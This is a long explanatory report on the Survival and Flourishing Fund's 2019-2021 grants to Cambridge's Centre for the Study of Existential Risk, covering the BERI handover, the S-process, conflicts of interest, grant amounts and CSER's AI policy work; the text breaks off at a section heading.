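# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's early grants to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

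## CSER, Jaan Tallinn and the change from BERI to SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Many of the groups it supports work on existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Between 2019 and 2021, SFF recommended a handful of grants to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had co-founded. Two more grants went to an American charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), for its help to CSER. Together, these grants total $292,000 in SFF's table. BERI had distributed Tallinn's money until SFF took over much of that work in 2019, so this history begins some years before SFF's first grant.

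### The centre and its co-founder

Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded CSER in November 2012 with Tallinn and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. The date and names come from *Existential Risk*, a case study that Cambridge submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the periodic assessment of research at British universities. The case study gives the centre's remit as studying and mitigating risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse. This is a little wider than existential risk in the strict sense, since a civilisation might collapse and later recover.

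AI is only part of CSER's remit. In a report on the four months after September 2019, around the time of the first SFF grants, CSER listed four research areas: global catastrophic biological risks, extreme risks to the global environment, risks from artificial intelligence, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Some of its work has little to do with computing. Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who chaired CSER, co-organised a workshop with the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences in 2014 and urged the Pope to speak about climate change, and CSER's philosophers have written on what the living owe to future generations. CSER (2019) told its management board that, besides doing research, it developed strategies for reducing these risks and fostered a worldwide community of academics, technologists and policy-makers.

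Tallinn's own interest is narrower and centres on AI. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile in Popular Science's Winter 2018 issue, he had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company and was looking for something to do when he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in 2007. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, argued that an AI much cleverer than people could end human civilisation. Tallinn spent most of a year reading the essays, met Yudkowsky, and gave $5,000 to the institute where he worked, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2018 Tallinn was funding 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, in the hope that one of them might work. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate of $900 million for his net worth in 2019, and described him as an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and a co-founder of a second organisation in the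 field, the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts.

CSER was one of the 11. The magazine reported that it had 20-odd researchers, working on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. Tallinn told the reporter that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs", meaning that people who came to work on climate change might become interested in AI. This was a single remark over a college dinner, and he may have been half joking. Still, it points to a difficulty with the later grants, because a donor who cares mostly about AI was giving to a centre that spends on much else.

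According to the same profile, Tallinn initially spent close to $200,000 on CSER. This figure covers only the start and is not a total of his personal giving up to 2019. It is about two thirds of what SFF would later recommend over three years for CSER and its collaboration with BERI. The centre had very little other money at the time, as the founders had announced it before they had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach and staff time spent on grant applications. One of those applications, to the European Research Council, reached the final round but failed. CSER reported the failure in a notice that also thanked two new sponsors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, for building on the seed funding from Tallinn, its first donor.

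Tallinn also kept a formal tie to CSER, which lists him as a co-founder and advisory board member on its page *Jaan Tallinn*.

### BERI and its grants programme

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, founded BERI in early 2017. He wanted to help research groups that had money in their university accounts but struggled to spend it on assistants, contractors or technical help. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) announces a grant of $14,838 to BERI, one of its first, towards the $50,000 that Critch had requested. It argues that a non-profit outside any university can help several groups and can move faster than a university does. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, funded BERI to work with one Berkeley group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its staff also thought BERI could plausibly do as much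 for other academic institutions, and BERI went on to help CSER.

BERI also ran a separate grants programme. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates its announcement to 25 September 2017, with first grants of $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn donated about $5 million to the programme in December 2017.

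Tallinn's gift was large for a charity less than a year old. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a digest of the charity's tax filings, puts its 2017 revenue at about $8.3 million and its spending at less than $700,000, so the gift made up some 60% of the year's income. Over 2018 and 2019 BERI took in about $2.5 million and spent about $7.3 million, a figure that includes its services to researchers as well as its grants. Its net assets fell from $7.6 million to $2.9 million. The accounts are consistent with one donor supplying most of BERI's money at the end of 2017 and BERI spending most of it over the next two years.

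If any of this money reached CSER, it would be easy to mistake for SFF money, since the donor was the same and the dates are close. Rice's timeline lists nine grants that BERI made from September 2017 to March 2018, worth $1,375,000 in all. None went to CSER. All nine went to American organisations, with $1 million going to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian group that teaches reasoning skills. But the timeline ends in April 2018, more than a year before the programme moved from BERI to SFF, so it would not show any later grants to CSER.

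The tax data do not settle whether BERI made a grant to CSER between April 2018 and the handover. Intellispect, another digest of filings, counts 18 grants by BERI worth about $5.9 million from 2018 to 2022, but names the recipients only for 2022. Even the full returns might not identify a grant to CSER. BERI's 2023 return lists foreign grants by region, with $586,336 for Europe and no recipient's name. If the earlier returns follow the same layout, they would not show that a payment made directly to Cambridge was for CSER. A BERI grant in that period therefore remains possible, though there is no positive sign of one. It would not affect the $292,000, all of which comes from SFF's own published rounds, the earliest of them in the third quarter of 2019.

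### The handover of 2019

By late August 2019 BERI had decided to stop making grants to organisations on Tallinn's behalf. Griffes (2019) copied the announcement to a discussion forum on 27 August under the title *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. BERI would hand its role to one or more separate teams. Critch, who had been "instrumental" in making the grants, would oversee the transfer and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would continue to fund grants in the same field through other bodies. BERI kept the grants to individuals that were part of its university collaborations, and had not decided what to do about the open competitions for individuals that it had run in autumn 2018 with Tallinn's support.

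On 9 September Griffes added that SFF now seemed to be running some of Tallinn's grant-making for organisations, and that it was taking applications until 4 October. Those applications were for the last round of 2019. SFF's table of grants also lists a third-quarter round, so its first recommendations must have come within a few weeks of the announcement, or even before it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says on its website that its first money came from a grant of approximately $2 million in 2019 from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, which Tallinn's donations had funded. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped to devise the S-process, its method for turning several advisers' estimates of the value of extra money into grant amounts. The move from BERI to SFF changed how grant recipients were chosen, but the donor and the main organiser stayed the same.

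In SFF's table, recommendations from its own account come to $880,000 for the third quarter of 2019 and $920,000 for the fourth, and CSER is listed in both rounds. The total of $1.8 million is most of what BERI had transferred to SFF at the start. Individual grants can't be traced to particular deposits, and the account must have had other income before long, because the 2020 recommendations take the running total well past $2 million. But it is reasonable to infer that CSER's 2019 grants from the account were money that Tallinn had earlier given to BERI.

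BERI took some time to close its own grant programme. In its filing for 2022, as Intellispect reproduces it, BERI reported that it had finished administering its last grants to individuals, closed the programme and passed the remaining money to another organisation for similar work. One of its two domestic grants to organisations that year was $20,996 to a charity called Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, with the stated purpose "Survival and Flourishing". That grant was probably the remaining money. BERI has since concentrated on its original job of helping university research groups free of charge. SFF has grown much larger since it began, and expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main round of 2026.

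### How to read an SFF grant

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give, and most of the money never belongs to it. The closest thing it has to its own money is a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a Californian charity, listed as "SFF DAF" in the table of grants. The charity that hosts such a fund legally owns the money and makes the final decision on each payment, though it normally follows the donor's advice. This is one reason SFF publishes recommendations. A recommendation is an amount that a donor intends to pay, and it does not prove that the money arrived.

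The table lists each organisation alongside its receiving charity, the legal body that takes the money on the organisation's behalf. The two often differ. CSER is part of a university, so a grant for CSER has to go to the university or to a charity that can pass it on. Someone searching the receiving charities' accounts for "CSER" could easily miss the grants.

The table's last column gives the purpose of each grant. For CSER, as for nearly every recipient in those years, it is general support, meaning money not tied to a named project. A charity that receives money for the general support of CSER should spend it on CSER, but CSER may use it for a biologist's salary, a workshop on AI or the office rent. The table lists no grants earmarked for CSER's AI work.

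Tallinn is connected to these grants in three ways. He co-founded CSER and sits on its advisory board, so a grant to the centre is partly a grant to his own project. He was BERI's donor, so money listed under "SFF DAF" can have come from him although his name does not appear there. He is also what SFF calls a Funder, a donor whose money is allocated in a funding round, which is why later entries for CSER name him.

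Tallinn can easily be mistaken for two separate funders of BERI. The EA Forum's reference page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (the forum is the effective altruism movement's main discussion site) lists more than $7 million from Tallinn and, separately, more than $1.6 million from SFF in BERI's income up to July 2022. But in SFF's table, the 2020 and 2021 recommendations that name Tallinn as the source and BERI as the receiving charity add up to $1,616,000, including $57,000 for BERI's work with CSER. The $1.6 million listed under SFF therefore looks very much like Tallinn's money too.

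## How SFF decided what CSER would get

CSER's 2019 grants came out of two rounds, and SFF explained its method only for the second. For the third quarter of 2019, SFF's table lists grants to six organisations, all funded from SFF's own account, but SFF names no Recommenders for that round. A sentence above the table attributes every grant in it to either the S-process or an "Initiative Committee", so the S-process may already have been in use. But that sentence covers every round up to 2026 and may not be accurate for this one. Critch probably helped make the third-quarter choices, since he was overseeing the transfer from BERI that summer, but it is not known who else took part.

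### Six Recommenders and two Funders

Much more is known about the fourth quarter because the Survival and Flourishing Fund published its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). Five of the six Recommenders agreed to be named: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Critch and Habryka had both helped to build the method the group used. Habryka described his part to Austin Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026).

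The two Funders were Tallinn and SFF itself. SFF's money had also come from Tallinn, but the two had separate preferences. SFF did not disclose who set its preferences.

Each Recommender estimated a marginal utility function for the applicants, meaning how much good the next dollar to a group would do, given what the group had already received. This value normally falls as a group receives more, because it pays for its most pressing needs first. The Funders then estimated, in the same way, how much good it would do to let each Recommender direct the next dollar. All these functions went into a spreadsheet that could simulate (hence the "S" in "S-process") where the money would go if a Funder trusted one Recommender more and another less.

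At least in later rounds, Recommenders and Funders revised their first estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes Recommenders adjusting their functions as they discussed the applications with each other, and Funders adjusting theirs too. In both rounds, Funders could also make some final adjustments to the amounts after the spreadsheet had calculated them.

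### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published the real ones for CSER. A Funder has $80,000 to divide between CSER and a rival group, and consults two Recommenders, A and B. Each Recommender scores how much good the next $1,000 would do.

| | Score for CSER's next $1,000 | Score for the rival's next $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10, less 0.1 for every $1,000 CSER already has | 5, less 0.05 for every $1,000 the rival already has |
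| Recommender B | 5, less 0.05 for every $1,000 CSER already has | 10, less 0.1 for every $1,000 the rival already has |

If the Funder trusts A and B equally, they take turns allotting $1,000 at a time. A gives the first $1,000 to CSER, because A scores it at 10 for CSER and 5 for the rival, and B gives the first $1,000 to the rival. After ten turns each, both groups have $10,000, and A scores the next $1,000 at 9 for CSER and 4.5 for the rival. A keeps giving to CSER and B to the rival until the money runs out, leaving each group with $40,000.

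Now suppose the Funder gives A three times B's weight, so that A allots $3,000 for every $1,000 from B. CSER gets $60,000 and the rival $20,000. At those amounts, A's two scores both equal 4, so giving A more weight would change nothing. Even if A decided alone, CSER would get the first $50,000 and $10,000 of the last $30,000, and the rival would get the other $20,000.

The size of a grant also depends on how much money a Recommender thinks the group can use. A's score for CSER reaches zero at $100,000. If A thought CSER could use $200,000, the score would fall half as fast, and A, deciding alone, would give CSER all $80,000. A small grant can therefore mean that the Recommenders doubted the group could use much more money, even if they thought well of it.

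The example follows the outline of SFF's description but simplifies it. The real round had six Recommenders, and its published list has 20 organisations. SFF did not publish a formula for 2019. Taking turns in steps of $1,000 comes from later rounds, but every amount on the 2019-Q4 list is a multiple of $10,000, so either the steps were bigger or someone rounded the results. The example also uses a fixed weight of three to one, whereas a Funder's trust in a Recommender could change as money was allocated, so A might direct most of the first $40,000 and a smaller share of the rest. Finally, the example leaves out the Funders' final adjustments, which could have changed any of the amounts.

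The two Funders chose different amounts, although they drew on the same six Recommenders. Nine organisations are listed with an amount from each Funder. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, was given $10,000 by SFF and $130,000 by Tallinn. CSER, by contrast, got the larger share from SFF. The Funders may have weighted the Recommenders differently, changed the amounts afterwards, or split the total between them.

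### Why one keen Recommender is enough

SFF's method generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. SFF warned readers that its list did not represent the group's average opinion.

Suppose that, in the same example, B instead decides that money for CSER would do no good at all, and scores it at zero throughout. With equal weights, CSER still gets $40,000 under the S-process, because A's half of the money goes there regardless of what B thinks. If the Funder had averaged the two sets of scores, CSER would have started at 5 and the rival at 7.5, and CSER would have ended with $28,000, which is $12,000 less.

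A good argument for this method is that a committee that needs agreement tends to pass over unusual projects that only one member understands, and few people can judge every subject in existential risk. In the SFF form for 2020, reviewers choose which applications to evaluate, so a biologist's project need not depend on a programmer's opinion. The drawback is that one mistaken enthusiast can direct a good deal of money. The method also gives Recommenders a reason to understate their support. Habryka told Chen that someone might rank a group low because they expected others to fund it, which would free their own share for something else. Habryka's answer is that the Funder acts last and can look for this behaviour before committing any money. By 2026 Funders could also defer to a "mean recommender", which averages everyone's scores. SFF's account of the 2019 round does not mention this option.

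CSER's place on the 2019-Q4 list could reflect broad support, or one enthusiast and five people who were lukewarm or had no view. The only thing the list shows about all six Recommenders is that none of them vetoed CSER. Each could keep any organisation off the published list without the others' agreement. The lack of a veto is weak evidence in CSER's favour, since a Recommender who had mild doubts, or who had barely looked at CSER, would probably have let it through.

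The veto withheld only the group's public endorsement, so a Funder could still make the grant. SFF promised to list all its own grants on its website eventually, endorsed or not. It made no such promise about Tallinn's personal grants, so the 2019-Q4 list may not include everything he funded as a result of the round.

### Conflicts of interest

Tallinn helped decide on grants to a centre he had co-founded. As a Funder, he chose how far to trust each Recommender and could alter the amounts at the end. This hardly matters for the grant in his own name, because people may give their own money to projects they helped start. It matters somewhat more for the grant from SFF's account, because Tallinn had already given that money to charity, and whoever advised on it was supposed to choose for a charitable purpose and not for him. Tallinn's own grant to CSER was less than half the size of SFF's,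 which suggests that he was not pushing his own project, unless the Funders were simply dividing a total between them.

A bigger problem is that the grants may not be an outside judgement of CSER's quality. SFF did not explain how it picked the panel in 2019. By late 2021 Tallinn was choosing the candidates for the panel himself, aiming for a variety of views and leaving part of the final selection to chance. If he did something similar in 2019, then a co-founder of CSER invited the people who assessed it.

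Critch had founded both BERI, which helped CSER, and SFF, one of the two Funders. SFF has not disclosed whether he also set its preferences. If he did, he was deciding how much weight his own opinion should carry. BERI gained nothing directly from the round, because no grant on the list went to it and CSER's money was to go through Cambridge in America. The available evidence shows at most that Critch had reason to wish CSER well.

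Critch had a more direct tie to another recipient, the Center for Applied Rationality, which he co-founded and which appears on the same list with money from both Funders. There were similar ties in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names Habryka among the Recommenders and lists $1,055,000 for LessWrong, his own organisation, and $898,000 for Critch's work at Berkeley. It also recommends money for CSER and for CSER's collaboration with BERI. Critch would have had a clear interest in the collaboration's grant, which BERI was to receive. He is not among the four named Recommenders, but two others stayed anonymous.

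None of this proves that anyone scored their own organisation. The people who knew enough to judge these applications often ran or had founded the groups that were applying. Excluding every such group would have left SFF with few applicants or few judges, so it needed a rule about who could direct money to whom.

SFF had a conflict-of-interest policy by late 2021. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start of the round and voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the group concerned, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not allot money to that group. The other Recommenders could still fund it. It is unclear whether this rule existed in 2019. SFF's announcements for 2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and 2021-H1 contain no conflict-of-interest policy, and no known published SFF policy covers CSER's 2019 grants.

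Such a rule could have reduced CSER's grant, depending on who its supporters were. In the invented example with equal weights, if A had a conflict and left the whole $80,000 to B, CSER would get $20,000 instead of $40,000. If Critch was CSER's main supporter on the panel, CSER might have lost a large part of its grant had he stood aside, but it might have lost nothing if its main supporter had no connection to CSER or BERI. Without the scores, there is no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

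The rule described for late 2021 applied to Recommenders, and none of the three announcements mentions a comparable restriction on Funders. Under the announced terms, Funders could make grants that the process had not endorsed and talk to Recommenders outside it as much as they liked. Nothing in the S-process could have stopped Tallinn from funding CSER. He could hear other people's opinions through it first, and the veto could leave his grant without the panel's public approval.

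### The missing reasons

SFF has not published its reasons for any of CSER's grants, and no Recommender's notes on CSER are known. The 2019-Q4 list also does not show what CSER had asked for.

SFF let recommenders share their own documents from the round, even publicly, as long as they respected applicants' privacy and did not expose anonymous colleagues. But an applicant might reasonably expect confidentiality, and the following year SFF put that expectation in writing. Under its *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020), reviewers needed separate permissions, which applicants could decline, to reveal that a group had applied, how much it had requested, what scores it had received or what reviewers had written about it.

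The same form gives some idea of what information Recommenders had. Applicants supplied a one-page budget, anonymised salaries, an organisation chart and a plan for impact in one to three sentences. They named the other funders they were approaching and any who had turned them down, and explained what they would do with only part of the money. The 2019 form may have differed, though applicants in the last round of that year also had to complete a long document about their organisation. If CSER supplied a similar budget, the Recommenders would have seen how it proposed to divide the money among AI, biology and running costs. Neither CSER nor SFF has published that budget.

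## The grants one by one: amounts, routes and purposes

SFF published six grant recommendations benefiting CSER between 2019 and 2021, totalling $312,000. Four were for the centre itself and two for its collaboration with BERI. In the round names, Q stands for quarter and H for half-year.

| Round | Source | Amount | Receiving charity | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | SFF | $40,000 | University of Cambridge | General support |
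| 2019-Q4 | SFF | $50,000 | Cambridge in America | General support of CSER |
| 2019-Q4 | Tallinn | $20,000 | Cambridge in America | General support of CSER |
| 2020-H1 | Tallinn | $20,000 | BERI | General support of the BERI-CSER collaboration |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn | $145,000 | Cambridge in America | General support of CSER |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn | $37,000 | BERI | General support of the BERI-CSER collaboration |
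| Total | | $312,000 | | |

Of the $312,000 total, $90,000 came from SFF's own account and $222,000 from Tallinn. Cambridge in America, the US charity through which American donors give to the university, was to receive $215,000 (69%), BERI $57,000 (18%) and the university itself $40,000 (13%). More than half of the money came from the first round of 2021. Neither CSER nor the collaboration appears in any later round up to 2026.

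### Why SFF's list comes to $292,000

The combined table on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website has only five of these six lines. The five add up to $292,000 because the table leaves out Tallinn's $20,000 from the last quarter of 2019. It also omits the rest of Tallinn's grants from that round, which SFF's original announcement lists as 15 grants worth $1,090,000 in total. SFF gives no reason. Perhaps the table began as a record of SFF's own grants and nobody went back to add Tallinn's, which appear in it from 2020 onwards.

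Searching the table can produce other wrong totals. A search for "CSER" finds only the two BERI lines, worth $57,000. A search for the centre's full name finds the other three lines, worth $235,000, but misses the collaboration. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* puts CSER's funding from SFF at over $200,000 as of June 2022. That is consistent with both the $235,000 and the $255,000 CSER received if Tallinn's missing grant is included, so it gives no reason to suspect a seventh grant.

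### CSER's share of each round

| Round | All recommendations | CSER and the collaboration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | $880,000 | $40,000 | 4.5% |
| 2019-Q4 | $2,010,000 | $70,000 | 3.5% |
| 2020-H1 | $1,820,000 | $20,000 | 1.1% |
| 2021-H1 | $9,756,000 | $182,000 | 1.9% |

CSER's grant was the smallest of the six in the third quarter of 2019. In the next round, CSER ranked eleventh out of 20 organisations, with $70,000 compared with an average of about $100,000. It received 5.4% of SFF's money and 1.8% of Tallinn's. The combined table reflects only the 5.4% share because it omits Tallinn's half of the round.

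The 2021 grants were a large increase in dollars, but the round was almost five times the size of the one in late 2019, and CSER received a smaller share of it. CSER's grants therefore grew more because SFF's rounds grew than because of any rise in CSER's standing with the people who ran them.

Jed McCaleb was also a Funder in the 2020-H1 and 2021-H1 rounds. SFF lists no grant from him to CSER or to BERI's collaboration with CSER, although in 2021 he supported BERI's work with groups at Oxford and Stanford.

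### Three ways to pay

The first grant went to the "Chancellor, Masters and Scholars of the University of Cambridge", the university's legal name. This is the most direct way to pay CSER, and the university's fundraising site has a page for donors interested in the centre, titled *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. However, an American charity held SFF's account, and US rules generally require such a charity either to make extra checks before paying a foreign organisation or to follow up how that organisation spends the money.

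A grant to Cambridge in America avoids most of this work, because one American charity is paying another. Cambridge in America then passes the money to the university for CSER. That may be why SFF changed routes between the third and fourth quarters of 2019, though it did not explain the change. The money is harder to trace this way, because there are two payments to find and the second may be part of a much larger transfer to Cambridge.

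Money sent by either route ends up inside the university. CSER can use it to pay university staff, but has to follow the university's procedures for hiring and buying. When a grant goes to BERI, the money stays in BERI's account, and BERI pays for whatever the researchers need. CSER doesn't handle the money, so the $57,000 might not appear in Cambridge's accounts.

### BERI's help

BERI's *Mission* (2021) names CSER among the academic groups it works with and describes its contribution as flexible funding, services and resources. SFF's table doesn't show what BERI bought for CSER with the $57,000. The best place to look for individual purchases is the charity's annual reports from 2020 onwards, which are linked from its web page *Transparency* and which BERI describes as qualitative summaries of all its activities. The reports for 2020 and 2021 cover the years of the two grants, and the 2022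 report would cover any money left over.

In January 2022 BERI also asked 58 of the researchers it helped, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, whether the help had mattered, and 28 replied. On average, they thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, that 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort on their part, and that BERI had hindered only 1%. One respondent praised "simple, straightforward help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", while another complained of losing BERI's support after leaving the organisation it was helping.

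These are good results, but they are weak evidence about CSER. Someone there probably received the survey, but it was anonymous, so there is no way to tell whether they answered. Half of those asked did not reply, and those who did were getting a free service they presumably wanted to keep. The averages also give every collaboration equal weight, though BERI acknowledges that some had more projects than others. Because the averages count projects rather than dollars, they don't show that 35% of the $57,000 paid for things that would not otherwise have happened.

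BERI may have spent more than $57,000 on CSER. Tallinn was due to give BERI $247,000 for general support in the second half of 2020, and BERI could have spent some of that on any of its collaborators. Still, CSER seems to have been one of the smaller collaborators. In the 2021-H1 round, BERI's collaboration with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was due to receive $495,000 from Tallinn and McCaleb together, about 13 times as much as its collaboration with CSER.

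### What "general support" leaves out

All six grants are for general support, a purpose that does not specify the subject of the work, a period in which CSER had to spend the money, or a member of staff. SFF's table also does not show whether the university kept part of a grant for overheads or whether CSER had to report back.

EA Funds disclosed more than SFF did about a smaller grant from the same period. Its *May 2021* (2021) lists $6,917 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a research assistant to work under CSER's Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, who wanted to apply the lessons of COVID-19 to preventing and mitigating global catastrophes. The grant was about a twentieth of the $145,000 that SFF recommended that year.

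The grant's vague purpose is useful to CSER. A centre that relies on project grants often has trouble paying for the months between them, or for an administrator whom no single project needs full-time, and general support can cover both. The vagueness also makes it harder to tell later what the money achieved. If CSER used the $145,000 to keep an AI researcher for two years, the grant helped produce that researcher's papers, but if the money went on rent, it helped everyone at the centre a little.

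### Recommended is not the same as paid

SFF's grant listings don't establish that it paid CSER the full $312,000. In its announcements for 2019-Q4 and 2021-H1, SFF warned that some of the listed grants "might not happen" if the Funders found them too difficult or slow to complete. The combined table isn't limited to completed payments either, since one entry from 2024 has the word "Pledged" in place of the receiving charity's name.

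The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems to have revised some entries. Its 2021-H1 announcement lists $253,000 for two named researchers' work on AI governance. The combined table lists the same amount from the same donor, but names the Centre for the Governance of AI as the recipient. CSER's two entries from that round are the same in both places, and so is SFF's $50,000 from 2019-Q4. These matches rule out some copying errors, but the table could easily repeat an announced amount that nobody paid.

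Most of these grants were small and routine, and Cambridge was an established recipient, so they were probably paid. Only those who sent or received the money could confirm this. The sender of SFF's own grants was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts SFF's account. Its tax returns should list payments to Cambridge in America, though perhaps as one sum that includes gifts from its other donors. A grant recommended in the last quarter of 2019 may well appear in the 2020 figures.

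BERI's money is no easier to check this way. Grantable, a website that compiles American tax filings, lists five entries for grants from the same foundation to BERI, totalling $12.9 million from 2020 to 2024. These look like annual totals, which would not show a $20,000 grant for work with CSER separately. BERI's transparency page lists only donors who have given permission to be named, and it sometimes names the person who advised on a gift instead of the charity that legally made it. A payment from Tallinn's account could therefore appear under his name on BERI's page and under the foundation's name in the tax data.

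Tallinn (2022) gave his own figures in *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview*, reporting $22 million of "endpoint grants" made in 2021, by which he seems to mean grants to groups that do the work themselves. He noted that $1.9 million of this went to organisations that pass money on, so the true figure might be a little lower. The $182,000 for CSER and its collaboration would be less than 1% of the total, so the total can't confirm it. Tallinn had also updated his philanthropy page with the results for 2021, and an entry there for CSER would be better evidence than anything in SFF's tables.

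### Cambridge grants that were not CSER's

SFF's table lists three other awards connected to Cambridge that could easily be mistaken for grants to CSER. The largest is $1 million from Tallinn for the research group of David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the faculty at the university's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. Tallinn made this grant and CSER's $145,000 grant in the same round, both through the charity Cambridge in America. SFF lists them separately, but someone who looked only at payments to the charity could not tell them apart.

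In 2024, SFF recommended $280,000 to the University of Cambridge for the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. This recommendation is harder to classify because the programme's subject overlaps with CSER's work on AI, and SFF's table does not show how the two are related. Even if they share researchers, the whole amount should not count as income for the centre, because the recommendation is for the programme. It also came three years after the last grant that names CSER.

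Haydn Belfield's $16,000 award, also from 2024, was for an individual, and SFF names Belfield as both the recipient and the receiving party. It was meant to top up a scholarship for research on the international governance of dangerous technologies, including AI. The award could be mistaken for a grant to CSER because *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists Belfield as an academic project manager at CSER.

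These three awards add up to $1,296,000. Including them would bring CSER's total to $1,608,000, more than five times the correct figure.

### CSER's larger funders

SFF's grants to CSER total $312,000, or $104,000 a year over the three calendar years from 2019 to 2021. Other funders have given CSER much more. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records an award of $2,744,668, almost nine times SFF's total, for a project based at CSER under Huw Price. The project ran from October 2015 to September 2018, so the award came to about $915,000 a year. Its aims were to study how to assess and manage the risks of new technologies, including AI and biotechnology, and to build a community of people working on them. It ended about a year before SFF's first grant, so much of CSER's early growth happened without SFF funding.

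The Future of Life Institute funded CSER later. Its *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $1 million and states that the institute's support had paid for a five-year post for CSER's next director, Matthew Connelly, who was to start in July 2023. According to the summary, CSER could not have recruited a director without this support. That is a strong claim, and CSER had good reason to praise a donor, but it does connect the money to a particular post.

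Tallinn co-founded the institute, so it is not entirely separate from him. SFF's table lists $630,000 for the institute between 2019 and 2020 from Tallinn and SFF's own account. There is no sign that any of this money went on to CSER, and adding the institute's grant to SFF's would be a mistake.

Of these three funders, only the Isaac Newton Trust, which funds work at Cambridge, gave support that clearly overlapped with SFF's. In March 2018 its trustees agreed to give £668,145 over five years towards salaries at CSER. This was then worth more than $900,000, about three times the total of all the SFF recommendations. The trust usually requires a department to find matching money, most often from outside the university. If it made that a condition for CSER, Tallinn's and SFF's grants might have helped to meet it and so to secure the trust's larger grant. Neither SFF nor the trust has published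 anything showing that this happened.

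## What CSER's AI risk work produced and how much the grants explain

SFF's grants were for general support, and there is no known breakdown of how CSER spent them. Judging the grants therefore requires looking at what CSER's AI researchers produced from mid-2019 onwards and asking which parts could have depended on the money. Most of this work was about policy rather than the engineering of safe systems. Its recurring contributors were Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield, Jess Whittlestone and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became CSER's co-director in 2019.

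### Checking developers' claims

The most ambitious item is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report from April 2020. Miles Brundage of the AI company OpenAI led it, and Avin and Belfield were among the main authors, alongside dozens of people from other institutions. They observed that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies kept to them. The report is about how to let outsiders check a company's claims against evidence, such as a claim that it tested a system for bias or protected its users' data.

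Brundage, Avin and their colleagues proposed ten mechanisms. The four institutional ones are independent audits, exercises in which a "red team" attacks a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for finding bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about accidents. The three software ones are records of how a developer built and tested a system, methods for interpreting its decisions, and ways to train it without exposing private data. The last three are secure hardware, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public money to give academics enough computing power to test companies' claims.

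The mechanisms depend on each other. An auditor needs good records, for example, and can't rely on them if the company can alter them unnoticed. The report recommends these mechanisms but doesn't show that they would work together in practice, and most of them need the cooperation of the companies under scrutiny.

CSER was involved from at least April 2019, when Avin co-led a two-day workshop on tools for building trust in AI development. In its report for April to September 2019, CSER said Belfield had spent a month at a leading AI company in San Francisco, working on a "multistakeholder report". CSER named neither the company nor the report, but the subject and timing fit this one.

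### Role play, publication and nuclear weapons

Avin also ran role-play exercises about the future of AI. Players act as leaders of companies and governments, and a facilitator works out the consequences of their decisions. Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described the method in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020). After more than 30 sessions, with between 3 and 70 players, the three researchers thought it promising for exploring possible futures and for training people to think about them.

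This is a modest finding, and the part about training is easier to believe. A game's designers decide what rivals gain by racing and by cooperating, so players who learn that cooperation matters may have learned it from the rules.

Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, a misinformation researcher, wrote a 2019 working paper on when to publish AI research that others could misuse. It focused on synthetic media, meaning audio, video, images or text that a machine has generated or altered. They separated the decision into what to release, when, and to whom, rather than recommending a single policy. A researcher could publish a paper but hold back the trained model, or give the model only to people who had passed some vetting. This is useful because people often argued as if the only options were to release everything or nothing.

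Avin's chapter on nuclear weapons, written with S. M. Amadae for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, focuses on AI in more peripheral systems that affect nuclear risk indirectly, rather than the obvious danger of a machine that controls missiles. One example would be software that filters intelligence for a commander, which could mislead the commander without being connected to a weapon. Avin and Amadae sorted these new threats into categories and considered policies for dealing with them, but they did not estimate how likely any of the threats is.

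### China and Europe

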